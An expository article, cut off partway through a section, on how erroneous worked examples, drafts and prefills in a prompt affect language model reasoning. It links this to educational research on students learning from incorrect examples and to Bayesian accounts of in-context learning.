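# How flawed worked examples in a prompt affect a language model's reasoning

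## Worked examples in a prompt and the ways they can be wrong

A large language model takes a passage of text, the prompt, and writes a plausible continuation. Prompts often contain worked examples, which are problems with step-by-step solutions, because a model that has just read a few solutions tends to do better on the next problem. Some of those solutions are wrong, since people gather examples from crowd-sourcing platforms, dialogue systems and machine-written text that can contain faulty reasoning, as Zhou, Tao and colleagues note in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024). A model may also read its own failed attempt before trying again. The model may copy a mistake, ignore it, or do better for having seen it, depending on the kind of mistake, where it appears in the text and what the prompt says about it.

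### Learning from the prompt

Until about 2020, people usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of solved cases. This changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the model GPT-3 and adapted it to tasks without fine-tuning. They wrote some solved cases into the prompt, added an unsolved one, and had the model continue the text. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt pairs sea with *la mer*, oysters with *huître* and window with *la fenêtre*, then gives the word cheese, which the model should answer with *fromage*. Brown and colleagues called this method in-context learning. The model adapts to the task using the text in the prompt, and its weights don't change. A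 demonstration is a worked example placed before a different problem that the model must solve. A few-shot prompt has several demonstrations (typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 tests), a one-shot prompt has one, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction.

How much a model learns from demonstrations is less clear than the word "learning" suggests. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 picks up a new task from its demonstrations or only recognises one from its training. The difference matters for flawed examples, because a model that needs the demonstration only to identify the task as addition can disregard bad steps, while a model that takes its procedure from the steps will take a bad procedure too. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) have since shown, in *Learning without training*, that a prompt changes the output of a transformer block, the repeating unit of current language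 models, in the same way as a small change to the block's weights would. This makes "learning" a fairly literal description, but it does not settle what a model takes from any particular example.

Many early demonstrations paired a question with only an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put the intermediate steps between the two. In its best-known example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The demonstration first states that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 to get the answer, 11. A model given a few such examples also writes out steps before answering its own problem. These steps are called its chain of thought, and the steps in a demonstration are called the rationale. Including a rationale means that a demonstration can have errors in any of its steps as well as in its answer.

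Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of thought before answering, without a demonstration to imitate. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes the chain as an internal search and names reinforcement learning, training that rewards good outcomes, as the most effective way to obtain it. In such chains a model may recheck its steps (self-verification), revise a step it finds to be wrong (self-correction), or return to an earlier point and try another route (backtracking), as *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) defines these terms. Whether these habits protect a model from other people's mistakes is an empirical question.

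### Six ways to work 47 + 38

Current models can add 47 and 38 without help, but the sum is a useful example because it is small enough to show each kind of error in one line.

| Version | Steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 7 + 8 = 15. 15 is 1 ten and 5 ones. Write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. | 85 |
| Correct answer, false step | 7 + 8 = 15. 15 is 5 tens and 1 one. Write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. | 85 |
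| Slip | 7 + 8 = 16. 16 is 1 ten and 6 ones. Write 6, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. | 86 |
| Dropped carry | 7 + 8 = 15. 15 is 1 ten and 5 ones. Write 5. 4 + 3 = 7. | 75 |
| True but irrelevant step | 7 + 8 = 15. 47 is a prime number. 15 is 1 ten and 5 ones. Write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. | 85 |
| Correct steps, wrong answer | 7 + 8 = 15. 15 is 1 ten and 5 ones. Write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. | 75 |

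Checking only final answers will not catch the version with the false step, which swaps tens and ones and then continues as if they had not been swapped. Models also produce such solutions on their own. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in the right answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. Zhou and colleagues create errors of this sort deliberately by inserting extra steps into a sound rationale. They leave the question and the final answer correct, so any effect on the model must come from the reasoning. Some of the inserted steps are true but irrelevant, such as a remark in the middle of an addition that the Earth has five oceans. Others are relevant but false. Whether a step is false can depend on the task. Much of their arithmetic is in base 9, where 5 + 5 = 10 is an error because the sum is written 11.

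The difference between the slip and the dropped carry comes from research on schoolchildren. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) call a child's errors systematic if some procedure produces them, and they call that procedure a bug. Someone who knows a child's bug can predict which problems the child will get wrong and what the wrong answers will be. For example, a child who always drops the carry will answer 74 to 26 + 58 but will get 42 + 36 right, since it needs no carrying. A slip allows no such prediction, because it is unintended and the child may do the next sum correctly.

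So a single example can't show whether an error is a slip or systematic. An answer of 75 to 47 + 38 could be either. A single answer also doesn't identify the rule behind it. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil whose teacher thought his answers were random for much of a school year. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the carried 1 and forgot the units digit, so he got 3191 for 2975 + 1828 and would get 71 for 47 + 38. Another pupil in the same report never cleared the carry after using it and kept adding it in later columns, so 328 + 917 became 1345. That pupil would answer 47 + 38 correctly, with 85, because there is no later column where the leftover carry would be added.

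The same point applies to experiments on models. An experimenter who wants a prompt to convey a wrong rule has to choose problems on which the rule gives a wrong answer, and usually more than one of them. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) automates this choice. It turns 101 documented student misconceptions, or "malrules", into small programs, such as one that multiplies without adding the carried digit, and constrains the numbers in each problem so that the malrule produces a wrong answer.

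The example in the last row of the table has the same wrong answer as the dropped-carry example, but its reasoning is correct. Its steps and its answer therefore conflict, and a model can't follow both. Experiments that corrupt only the answer therefore test something different from experiments that corrupt only the rationale, even when the examples in both are called incorrect.

### Where the error stands

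Suppose a prompt asks a model to solve 26 + 58 after showing it a demonstration that adds 47 + 38 but drops the carry and gets 75. That answer is no use for the new problem, but the model can copy the procedure, in which case it will answer 74 instead of 84.

Now suppose the model must solve 47 + 38 itself, and the prompt already contains a failed attempt, or draft, that gives 75. The model can copy 75 directly into its new answer, whether or not it also copies the procedure behind it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use full drafts in *Contextual Drag*. They collect wrong solutions from strong open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), place one or two in the prompt, and instruct the model to check each before solving the problem afresh. They call it contextual drag when a failed draft pulls a new answer towards a similar structure and similar errors. In *Pigeonholing*,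 Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) use drafts that can be as short as a bare wrong answer. It appears either as a suggestion in the user's message or in an earlier turn of the conversation, as though the model had given it.

Experimenters can also put an error in reasoning that the model has not finished. They do this with a prefill, text that they write as the start of the model's output and that the model then continues. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) insert a prefill into a reasoning model's long chain of thought and leave out the marker that would close it, so the model continues reasoning. For the running example, the prefill might be "7 + 8 = 15. Write 5. 4 + 3 = 7." Besides faulty solutions, they insert empty rambling, solutions to an unrelated question, and solutions to a slightly altered one (as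 if the problem had been 47 + 39).

How a model can avoid the error depends on the arrangement. It must avoid generalising from a bad demonstration. It can reject a bad draft, which is already complete, and start over. A bad prefill is part of the solution the model is still writing, so the model must break off partway through. The prompt writer can also help by adding an error label (a statement that an example, or a step in it, is wrong) or a contrastive pair (an incorrect and a correct solution to the same problem, shown side by side).

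### Measuring what the error does

The most common measure is loss of accuracy, which is the share of problems the model solves with a clean baseline prompt minus the share it solves with the flawed text in its prompt. A fall from 50% to 40% is a loss of 10 percentage points but a relative loss of 20%, and the two are easy to confuse.

The clean baseline can be either a correct version of the flawed material or no such material. Zhou and colleagues compare flawed demonstrations with clean versions of the same demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues compare a wrong draft with no draft, Nam and colleagues compare a wrong suggestion with none, and Yang and colleagues compare a prefill with none. The choice of baseline can reverse a result. If a model solves 40% of problems with no demonstrations, 60% with correct ones and 50% with flawed ones, the flawed demonstrations lower its accuracy by 10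 points relative to correct ones but raise it by 10 points relative to none. For drafts, no draft is the sensible baseline, since a correct draft of the same problem gives the answer away.

Some experiments also use only selected problems, so the losses they measure are little guide to the loss on an average problem. Cheng and colleagues keep only problems that the models supplying the drafts sometimes solve and sometimes fail. For one coding test, Nam and colleagues select problems that each model got wrong on its first try.

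A loss of accuracy does not prove that the model copied an error. Suppose a weak model attempts 47 + 38 a hundred times and is right 90 times, but only 70 times after it reads a draft that ends in 75. Of the 30 wrong answers, 27 might be 75, or only three might be, with the rest spread across 84, 86, 95 and other numbers. Accuracy falls by 20 points either way, but only the first pattern looks like copying. In the second, the draft may have disturbed the model by lengthening the prompt or by leading it to spend effort on checking. If the flawed examples are demonstrations, they may also have done no harm and merely failed to give the help that correct ones give. Zhou and colleagues also saw accuracy fall after true but irrelevant steps, when the prompt contained no error to copy.

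A model can also copy from the draft without losing accuracy. If it makes ten scattered errors without the draft and ten errors with it, all of them 75, it has copied the draft's answer but is no less accurate. Some invalid demonstrations do reduce accuracy only a little, but that alone doesn't show that the models ignored them.

Nam and colleagues therefore also count the share of wrong answers that repeat the shown error:

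repeat share = (wrong answers identical to the shown error) ÷ (all wrong answers)

In the example, the share of wrong answers that repeat the prompt's mistake is 27 out of 30, or 90%, for the first pattern and 10% for the second. This share needs a baseline. If a multiple-choice question has four options and the experimenter shows one of the three wrong ones at random, a model that ignored it would still repeat it in a third of its wrong answers. Open-ended questions have no such fixed baseline. Models can drop a carry without being shown a bad example, as Brown and colleagues found with GPT-3. In their mathematics and coding tests, Nam and colleagues often show a model its own most frequent mistake, which it would presumably make again anyway. The fair comparison is then with how often the model makes that mistake when the prompt does not contain it. The share also doesn't show how many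 errors there were. If a model gave only two wrong answers out of a hundred and both were 75, the share would be 100%.

The answer shown in a demonstration belongs to another problem, so the count should instead cover answers that the wrong rule predicts for the new problem, such as 74 for 26 + 58. A misconception written as a program, as in Chen and colleagues' library, can compute this answer for any new problem. A false step inside a solution that ends correctly leaves no wrong answer to count, so someone has to look for the step in the model's chain of thought.

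Structural similarity measures how closely a model reuses the shape of a solution, even when it doesn't reuse the exact answer. Cheng and colleagues use a number puzzle whose solutions can be drawn as trees, and count the edits needed to turn one tree into another (tree edit distance). They measure how far the wrong draft is from the answers the model gives after reading it, and how far it is from answers the model gave without seeing it. If the first distance is smaller, the draft has shaped the new attempts. This doesn't show that the draft harmed them, and Cheng and colleagues warn against reading the distance as a score. The correct solution of 47 + 38 and the one with the dropped carry are alike in nearly every step, so a model could follow the bad draft closely, restore the carry and get the right answer.

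## When incorrect examples help students and when they mislead them

Psychologists tested flawed worked examples on students long before anyone put them in prompts. In these experiments, an incorrect example (many papers call it an "erroneous example") is a worked example with at least one wrong step, usually a mistake that students often make. Students typically have to find, explain or correct the error, and later take a test on similar problems. On average, the results don't support the worry of some teachers, reported by Tsamir and Tirosh in 2005, that students who see an error will be more likely to make it. In some experiments, however, beginners learned less from incorrect examples than from correct ones.

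### The average effect

Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined the results of 42 papers. These papers supply 177 effect sizes, which compare students who studied incorrect examples with students who studied correct ones or solved problems themselves. The average effect was g = 0.136. The statistic g expresses the difference between two groups' mean scores in units of the spread of individual scores:

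g = (mean score with incorrect examples − mean score without them) ÷ (standard deviation within the groups)

Ignoring a minor correction for small samples, g = 0.136 is a difference of about 2 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied incorrect examples does better than about 55% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The benefit is statistically significant but weak. It was larger when students had to explain the errors or received an explanation of them than when there was no explanation.

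A second meta-analysis, *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023), covers worked examples in mathematics generally. It found an average effect of g = 0.48 across 55 studies, which would be about 7 points on the same test. Effects were larger in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that used incorrect ones, alone or mixed with correct ones.

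The difference between the two averages does not measure how much errors reduce learning, because the baselines differ. The 0.48 average is the gain from studying worked examples, usually compared with solving problems without them. The 0.136 average combines that comparison with a tougher one, in which the other students study correct examples.

The two analyses also seem to disagree about asking students to explain examples to themselves. Barbieri and colleagues found smaller effects in studies that used such prompts, whereas Alemdag and colleagues found that the prompts help with incorrect examples. Both could be right, because a student can often follow a correct solution without commentary, so a request to explain it may take time from practice, while a student who gets no explanation of a wrong step may never work out what is wrong with it. But both results come from comparing studies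 that may differ in many other ways, not from assigning students at random to explain or not. Incorrect examples also tend to come with a request to explain them, so the apparent drawbacks of prompts and of incorrect examples may partly be the same thing.

A systematic review of 40 studies by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) reached a similar conclusion without calculating a single average effect. According to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, they found that the benefit depends strongly on the prompts and feedback learners receive, the complexity of the task and learners' prior knowledge.

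### Whether the student can find the error

Große and Renkl (2007) gave university students worked examples in probability and asked them to explain the solutions. Some students received only correct examples, while others received a mixed set in which half contained errors. Students who already knew a lot about probability learned more from the mixed set. *Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) reports that those who knew little learned more from the correct examples and benefited from incorrect ones only when the researchers highlighted the errors. Highlighting labels the exact location of the error, so a weak student only has to work out why that step is wrong.

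Heemsoth and Heinze (2014) found the same pattern in sixth-graders who learned to multiply and divide fractions over 11 lessons. Pupils with high prior knowledge learned more from incorrect examples, and pupils with low prior knowledge learned more from correct ones. However, *The influence of the order and congruency* (2022), an experiment on example order that also reviews this literature, notes that Heemsoth and Heinze compared only the top and bottom quarters of the class. When they analysed prior knowledge as a continuous score across all pupils, they found no significant interaction. Große and Renkl did find one with a continuous score, so their result better supports the idea that prior knowledge decides who benefits from incorrect examples.

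Barbieri and Booth (2016) found that incorrect examples in algebra particularly helped students with low prior knowledge, which appears to contradict both. But their comparison group combined students who had studied correct examples with students who had only solved problems. A beginner might well learn more from a flawed solution than from struggling through another equation, and still learn most from a correct solution.

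The kind of error matters partly because some errors are harder to find. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, assigned 128 students to study code with syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither. A syntactic error, such as a missing bracket, breaks the rules of the programming language. Code with a semantic error may run but does the wrong thing, such as ending a loop one item too early. Students found and corrected the syntactic errors fairly accurately, and the more accurately they did so, the more they learned. They rarely found the semantic errors, which had no measurable effect on their learning.

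Beege and colleagues chose simple syntactic errors and complex semantic ones, so this result doesn't show whether the type of error or its difficulty made the difference. A subtle syntactic error might have helped beginners as little as the semantic ones did. The undetected errors also did no measurable harm. If students absorbed every procedure they read, those who missed a semantic error should have done worse afterwards than those who never saw it.

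Flawed solutions can also mislead students. In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, students thought aloud while looking for logical errors in written solutions. Most students of average ability read the solution immediately after the question and were easily led by it. Most students of high ability tried to write their own solution first, which gave them something to check the text against. It isn't clear that this habit itself protects students, because those who can solve the problem are more likely to try, and nobody assigned the average students to work that way.

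Almost all of this research concerns systematic errors, such as adding the denominators of two fractions, which reflect a misunderstanding. Researchers usually leave out random miscalculations. This makes sense for teaching, because a student can learn something general from a wrong rule but very little from someone else's slip. As a result, though, the human experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a worked example contains a random miscalculation such as 7 + 8 = 16.

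### A correct solution alongside the wrong one

*The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples for Learning* (Durkin, 2009; work later published as Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012) tested whether comparing correct and incorrect examples helped 74 fourth- and fifth-graders learn to judge the size of decimals. Students commonly think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. One group compared a correct example with an incorrect one, and the other compared two correct examples. The students who saw incorrect examples learned the correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts.

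Because every pupil compared two examples, the advantage can't come from comparison in general. It could come from comparing an error with a correct solution, or just from seeing the error. Durkin (2012), in *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, designed a larger experiment, with 342 pupils, to address this question.

*Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra* (Booth, Lange and colleagues, 2013) reports a study in ordinary algebra classes. Students practised equations with a computer tutor, a program that sets problems and guides the student through them, and also explained worked examples. Those who explained only incorrect examples gained a better conceptual understanding than those who explained only correct ones. A mixture was also better than correct examples alone, but no better than incorrect examples alone.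 These results don't show that students can do without correct solutions, because the tutor gave them guidance on correct procedures throughout.

Heemsoth and Kleickmann (2018), by contrast, found that incorrect examples alone were no better than correct examples alone, and that a mixture of the two was better than either. *The influence of the order and congruency* lists seven studies that compare a mixture with correct examples alone. Six favour the mixture, especially those in which the instructions told students to compare the two solutions. The seventh, by Huang (2017), found no significant difference.

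That count is hard to reconcile with Barbieri and colleagues' finding that studies with only correct examples had the largest effects. The seven studies are better evidence on this question because each compares the two kinds of material within one experiment. However, a count of favourable studies does not show how large the average benefit is, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that found no effect.

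There are reasonable arguments for showing students either the correct or the incorrect example first. Starting with the correct example gives beginners the procedure they need to spot the error. If students see the error first, they might be better prepared to notice how the correct solution differs. This second argument draws on "productive failure", Manu Kapur's proposal that students should attempt a hard problem, and probably fail, before anyone teaches them the method.

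*The influence of the order and congruency* tested the two orders on 83 university students. They learned three shortcuts from "Vedic mathematics", a system of mental arithmetic that was new to almost all of them. One shortcut multiplies two-digit numbers crosswise. For 61 × 26, the student multiplies the tens (6 × 2 = 12) and the units (1 × 6 = 6), then adds the two cross products (6 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 38). Combining these by place value gives 1200 + 380 + 6 = 1586. One error in the incorrect examples was to use only one cross product, which here could give 1200 + 360 + 6 = 1566.

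Each example had a heading that marked it as correct or erroneous, and students were prompted to work out why. Half saw the correct example first and half the incorrect one. Within each half, the second example used either the same numbers as the first or different ones. Neither the order nor the choice of numbers significantly affected how well students solved new problems. Students who saw the error first rated the material harder, averaging 34.0 against 31.1 on a scale from 6 to 42. They also judged their own progress more accurately, underestimating their final test scores by 12 percentage points, compared with 23 for students who saw the correct example first.

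The researchers also report an indirect effect. Seeing the error first made the material seem harder, and students who found it harder scored lower on two of the three shortcuts. This is weak evidence that the order caused lower scores. The researchers randomized the order, but they couldn't randomize how hard each student found the material, and struggling students will both report more difficulty and score worse.

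### Delayed benefits and null results

*Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which 208 middle-school students learned decimals. One group had to identify, explain and correct a fictional student's errors, and the other solved equivalent problems with feedback. The group that worked on errors did better on a delayed test and was better at judging whether its own answers were right, although it liked the lesson less. The advantage on the delayed test appeared among students with both low and high prior knowledge.

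McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) repeated the experiment with more students. The group with incorrect examples again did better on the delayed test, but there was no significant difference on the immediate test. A study with only an immediate test could therefore miss a real benefit. Both experiments compared incorrect examples with problem solving, so they don't show that an incorrect example is better than a correct one.

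Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019), in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, tested one explanation for the delay, that the errors made the lesson harder and the extra struggle helped students later. They analyzed logs of earlier decimal lessons with software that infers confusion and frustration from a student's actions. Students with incorrect examples were more confused and frustrated. But in both groups, the more confused and frustrated students scored lower on both the immediate and delayed tests. This link was weaker in the group with incorrect examples. Richey and colleagues conclude that these students learned more despite the confusion rather than because of it.

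Other experiments found no advantage. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues tested two versions of a fraction tutor on 75 undergraduates. In one version, a fictional student made a mistake such as 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/8. The undergraduate picked the error from three options, solved the problem correctly and then chose advice for the fictional student. The other version used the same six problems without the mistakes. Scores on an 18-question test rose in both groups, and the gains didn't differ significantly. A conference abstract by Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues, *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, reports the same result and appears to describe the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

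The evidence against a benefit is thin, however. A Bayesian analysis made the data only 2.8 times as likely under "no difference" as under "some difference", which Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues themselves class as anecdotal support. The average may also conceal opposite effects:

| Prior knowledge | Gain with incorrect examples | Gain with problem solving only | Difference as g |
|---|---|---|---|
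| Low | 5.59 points | 3.47 points | about +0.48 |
| High | 1.00 point | 2.00 points | about −0.50 |

The values of g follow from the published means and standard deviations. They look large, but each cell has only 15 to 19 students, and the interaction between prior knowledge and type of tutor was not quite significant (p = 0.058). The students with high prior knowledge also started at nearly 15 out of 18, so they had little room to improve.

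Small samples are a problem throughout this literature. If the true average effect is g = 0.136, an experiment needs about 850 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The fraction tutor study had fewer than 40 per group. The sample size in the Vedic mathematics study was chosen to detect a difference of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation, five times the average effect of incorrect examples. Neither null result rules out a modest benefit, and a small study that does find a significant benefit has probably overestimated it.

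In *Copying allowed*, Große (2018) had students copy out correct and incorrect solutions. *The influence of the order and congruency* cites this as a case where incorrect examples led to worse learning than correct ones. Copying may be an especially poor way to use an incorrect solution, because it requires students to reproduce every step without judging any of them.

### Why errors might teach

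The simplest explanation is that students learn what not to do, which psychologists call negative knowledge. In Robert Siegler's overlapping waves theory, a person knows several strategies for a type of problem, and these compete each time the person faces one. A pupil might sometimes compare decimals by their length and sometimes by their first digit. Learning why the first strategy fails makes the pupil less likely to use it, even if the pupil already knew the second. Heemsoth and Heinze found some direct support for this, since pupils who studied incorrect examples came to understand wrong strategies better. For pupils with low prior knowledge, however, this didn't improve their knowledge of fractions, so knowing that a procedure is wrong isn't enough if one has nothing to replace it with.

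Errors may also help by prompting students to think harder about the steps. According to Kurt VanLehn's cascade theory, people learn when they reach an impasse, where they don't know how to continue and have to reflect and repair their knowledge. Correct examples seldom cause an impasse. Siegler and Chen (2008) argue that students asked to explain why a step is correct can rely on the given answer, but to explain why a step is wrong, they must consider when it applies and when it doesn't.

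*Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures* (Barbieri and Silla, 2023) tested both explanations on data from an earlier experiment by Barbieri and Booth. In that experiment, 206 algebra students in 11 classrooms were randomly assigned to four groups. One group explained correct examples, and another explained the errors in incorrect examples. A third saw correct examples, followed by a question about a mistake someone could make in such a problem. The last group only solved problems.

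All three groups with examples improved their knowledge of the features of equations more than the problem-solving group did. Barbieri and Silla traced this to a drop in misconceptions, because students with examples made fewer of the targeted errors during practice. This supports the idea that misconceptions hold students back. Since correct examples worked as well, it doesn't show that students must see an error to lose a misconception. Only the students who had seen displayed errors were significantly better at solving equations than the problem-solving group. Their written explanations dealt more with the principles behind the procedures, and this statistically accounted for their advantage. The groups with correct examples scored in between and didn't differ significantly from either group.

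The Vedic mathematics experiment tested the impasse theory in a different way. A student who sees the correct solution to a sum and then an incorrect solution to the same sum should not reach an impasse, because the answer is already known. The error should therefore teach less than it would in a sum with new numbers. Whether the numbers were the same or new made no significant difference. The researchers took this as evidence against impasses and in favour of negative knowledge, although with 83 students they could easily have missed a small effect.

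Neither explanation accounts for the students who do worse. Psychologists usually explain their results with John Sweller's cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few items in working memory at once. Part of the load on working memory comes from the subject itself and part from how it is presented. An incorrect example adds to the load because the student must recall the correct steps, compare them with the written ones, find the mismatch, explain it and correct it. An expert can treat the correct procedure as a single item because it is already in long-term memory, but a beginner has to assemble it from pieces while also searching for the error.

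The theory predicts the expertise reversal effect, in which the same material can help an expert and hinder a beginner. It also explains why highlighting errors helped the weaker students in Große and Renkl's experiment, since they no longer had to search for them. And it fits Beege and colleagues' finding that syntactic errors lowered the mental load when students managed to correct them, because an error that is easy enough to find doesn't have to overload a beginner.

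### Six factors to test in any learner

These experiments suggest six factors to vary: the type of error, labelling, explanation, pairing, order and prior knowledge. Human studies often change several of them at once. For example, asking students to explain an error also labels it as an error. In most of the experiments above, the students also knew in advance that some examples were wrong, so we can learn little from the results about readers who mistake a flawed solution for a correct one.

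With a language model, an experimenter can change one factor at a time. The same model can solve the same problem after every version of the prompt, because in-context learning leaves its weights unchanged, whereas a student who has studied one version can't forget it before trying the next. For the same reason, the delayed benefit that Adams and McLaren found has no direct counterpart within a single prompt. The sum 47 + 38 is enough to set up each comparison:

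| Factor | Versions to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Error type | A slip (7 + 8 = 16) or a dropped carry | How easy the error is to notice |
| Labelling | The wrong solution with no label, with the heading "incorrect", or with the wrong line marked | The solution itself |
| Explanation | A labelled error with or without a sentence about the missing carry | The label and the length of the text |
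| Pairing | Two solutions, one wrong and one correct, or two correct solutions | The number of examples |
| Order | The correct solution before or after the wrong one | Both solutions and their labels |
| Prior knowledge | Learners who differ in how often they carry correctly without any examples | The examples and the test problems |

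## How a model reads a consistent error as the rule

Suppose a prompt contains three worked sums, 47 + 38 = 75, 26 + 58 = 74 and 19 + 64 = 73, each with steps that drop the carry, and then asks for 35 + 27. A pupil who can add would probably decide that the worksheet is wrong and answer 62. A language model may copy the error and answer 52, even if it can add perfectly well. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict how a text continues, and 52 is the most plausible continuation here because the examples suggest that the task isn't ordinary addition.

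### Inferring a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known formal version of this idea. In its example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although "a physicist" would also be true and the prompt never names nationality as the topic.

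Xie and colleagues trace this ability to the coherence of the training text. A biography that gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation tends to keep to that pattern, so a model can predict it better by inferring what kind of document it is. They call the unstated property that shapes a document a concept. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, namely the task, and the model can infer it in the same way. Bayesian inference gives each possible concept a starting probability and revises it as evidence arrives. The model's answer then depends on all the concepts that remain plausible:

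p(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term is the probability of a concept given the examples, and the term before it is the probability of an answer if that concept is the right one. With more examples, the probability concentrates on the concept that fits them best, and the model gives that concept's answer. The formula doesn't favour correct procedures. "Add the numbers" and "add the numbers but drop the carry" are both concepts, and the second fits the three sums better.

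Xie and colleagues proved that this works under idealised conditions. They assumed that a simple random process generates the training text and that the model matches its probabilities exactly. Errors then fall to the lowest possible level as examples accumulate, provided that each example favours the true concept over its rivals by more than the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together. Small networks that they trained on artificial text also became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. Worked steps make an example longer, so they may help a model identify the demonstrated rule, right or wrong, from fewer examples than it would need with bare answers.

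### Three dropped carries

With only two candidate rules, odds are easier to handle than probabilities:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of example 1 × likelihood ratio of example 2 × …

The prior odds compare the two rules before any examples. An example's likelihood ratio is its probability under one rule divided by its probability under the other. The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured them in a model. Suppose the prior odds of "drop the carry" to "add correctly" are 1 to 10,000, since most sums in print are right. For 47 + 38, someone who drops the carry gets 75 in 99 cases out of 100, while someone who normally adds correctly forgets the carry and gets 75 in 1 case out of 100. Each example with a dropped carry then has a likelihood ratio of 99 in favor of "drop the carry".

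| Dropped carries in the prompt | Odds of "drop the carry" against "add correctly" | Probability of "drop the carry" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | about 1 to 101 | about 1% |
| 2 | about 1 to 1 | about 50% |
| 3 | about 97 to 1 | about 99% |

One bad example barely matters here, and three are decisive, even though the model began almost certain that the task was ordinary addition.

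Unrelated errors don't accumulate as evidence in this way. Suppose the prompt gives 86 for 47 + 38 because of the slip 7 + 8 = 16. Neither rule produces 86, so that answer is about equally unlikely under both, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Three unrelated slips leave the odds near 1 to 10,000. Sums that need no carry, such as 42 + 36, don't change the odds, however many the prompt contains.

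A correct sum with a carry is about as strong evidence against the wrong rule as a dropped carry is for it. Adding one correct carry to a prompt with three dropped carries reduces the odds in favor of the wrong rule from 97 to 1 back to roughly even. On this account, an error's consistency matters more than the number of wrong answers.

The calculation treats every example as equally strong evidence, but later examples tend to add less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this with a formula in logarithms, where evidence adds instead of multiplying:

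log posterior odds = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the returns from additional examples diminish. With α = 0, the formula reduces to the simple calculation above. With α = 0.5, the dropped carry would need four examples instead of two to reach even odds, and nine instead of three to reach 97 to 1.

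Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula mainly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Their prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic one. As examples were added, the model's answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. The formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers. The researchers also added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards or away from the persona. This made the switch come after fewer or more examples, as a change in the prior odds would. A prompt could therefore contain many consistent errors with little visible effect until a few more change most of the answers.

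That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted several adjustable numbers to averages of the model's behaviour, and many theories could produce an S-shaped curve. They also considered only two concepts at a time. The formula may describe the model's behaviour well even if the model doesn't compute anything like it.

The prior should also depend on how complex the rule is. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which examines how models learn graphs from context, proposes that more complex hypotheses start with lower odds and so need more examples. If so, a model should need fewer examples to infer "always drop the carry" than "drop the carry only when the first number is odd".

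Current models can often infer a wrong rule from a single example if the prompt labels the error as systematic. Chen and colleagues showed nine models one wrong answer, described it as a student's systematic error, and asked how the same student would answer a new problem. The models predicted the student's wrong answer 56.1% of the time when the new problem had the same form, and 40.5% when it had a different one, such as a walking distance instead of a square root. Including the student's steps raised these figures to 64.6% and 46.5%. This fits the Bayesian account, since the steps may rule out some of the wrong rules that produce the same answer. When the researchers described the misconception without giving an example, the models applied it correctly only 32.3% of the time.

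These figures measure ability, not how often a model adopts a wrong rule unprompted. Telling the model that the student makes a systematic error rules out the hypothesis that the student did the work correctly, so the examples don't have to overcome prior odds like the 1 to 10,000 above.

### Random labels

Researchers first argued about wrong demonstrations in classification tasks, which have no rationale. Each demonstration pairs a text with a label, such as a film review with "positive" or "negative". (A label in this sense is an answer, not a warning that an example is wrong.)

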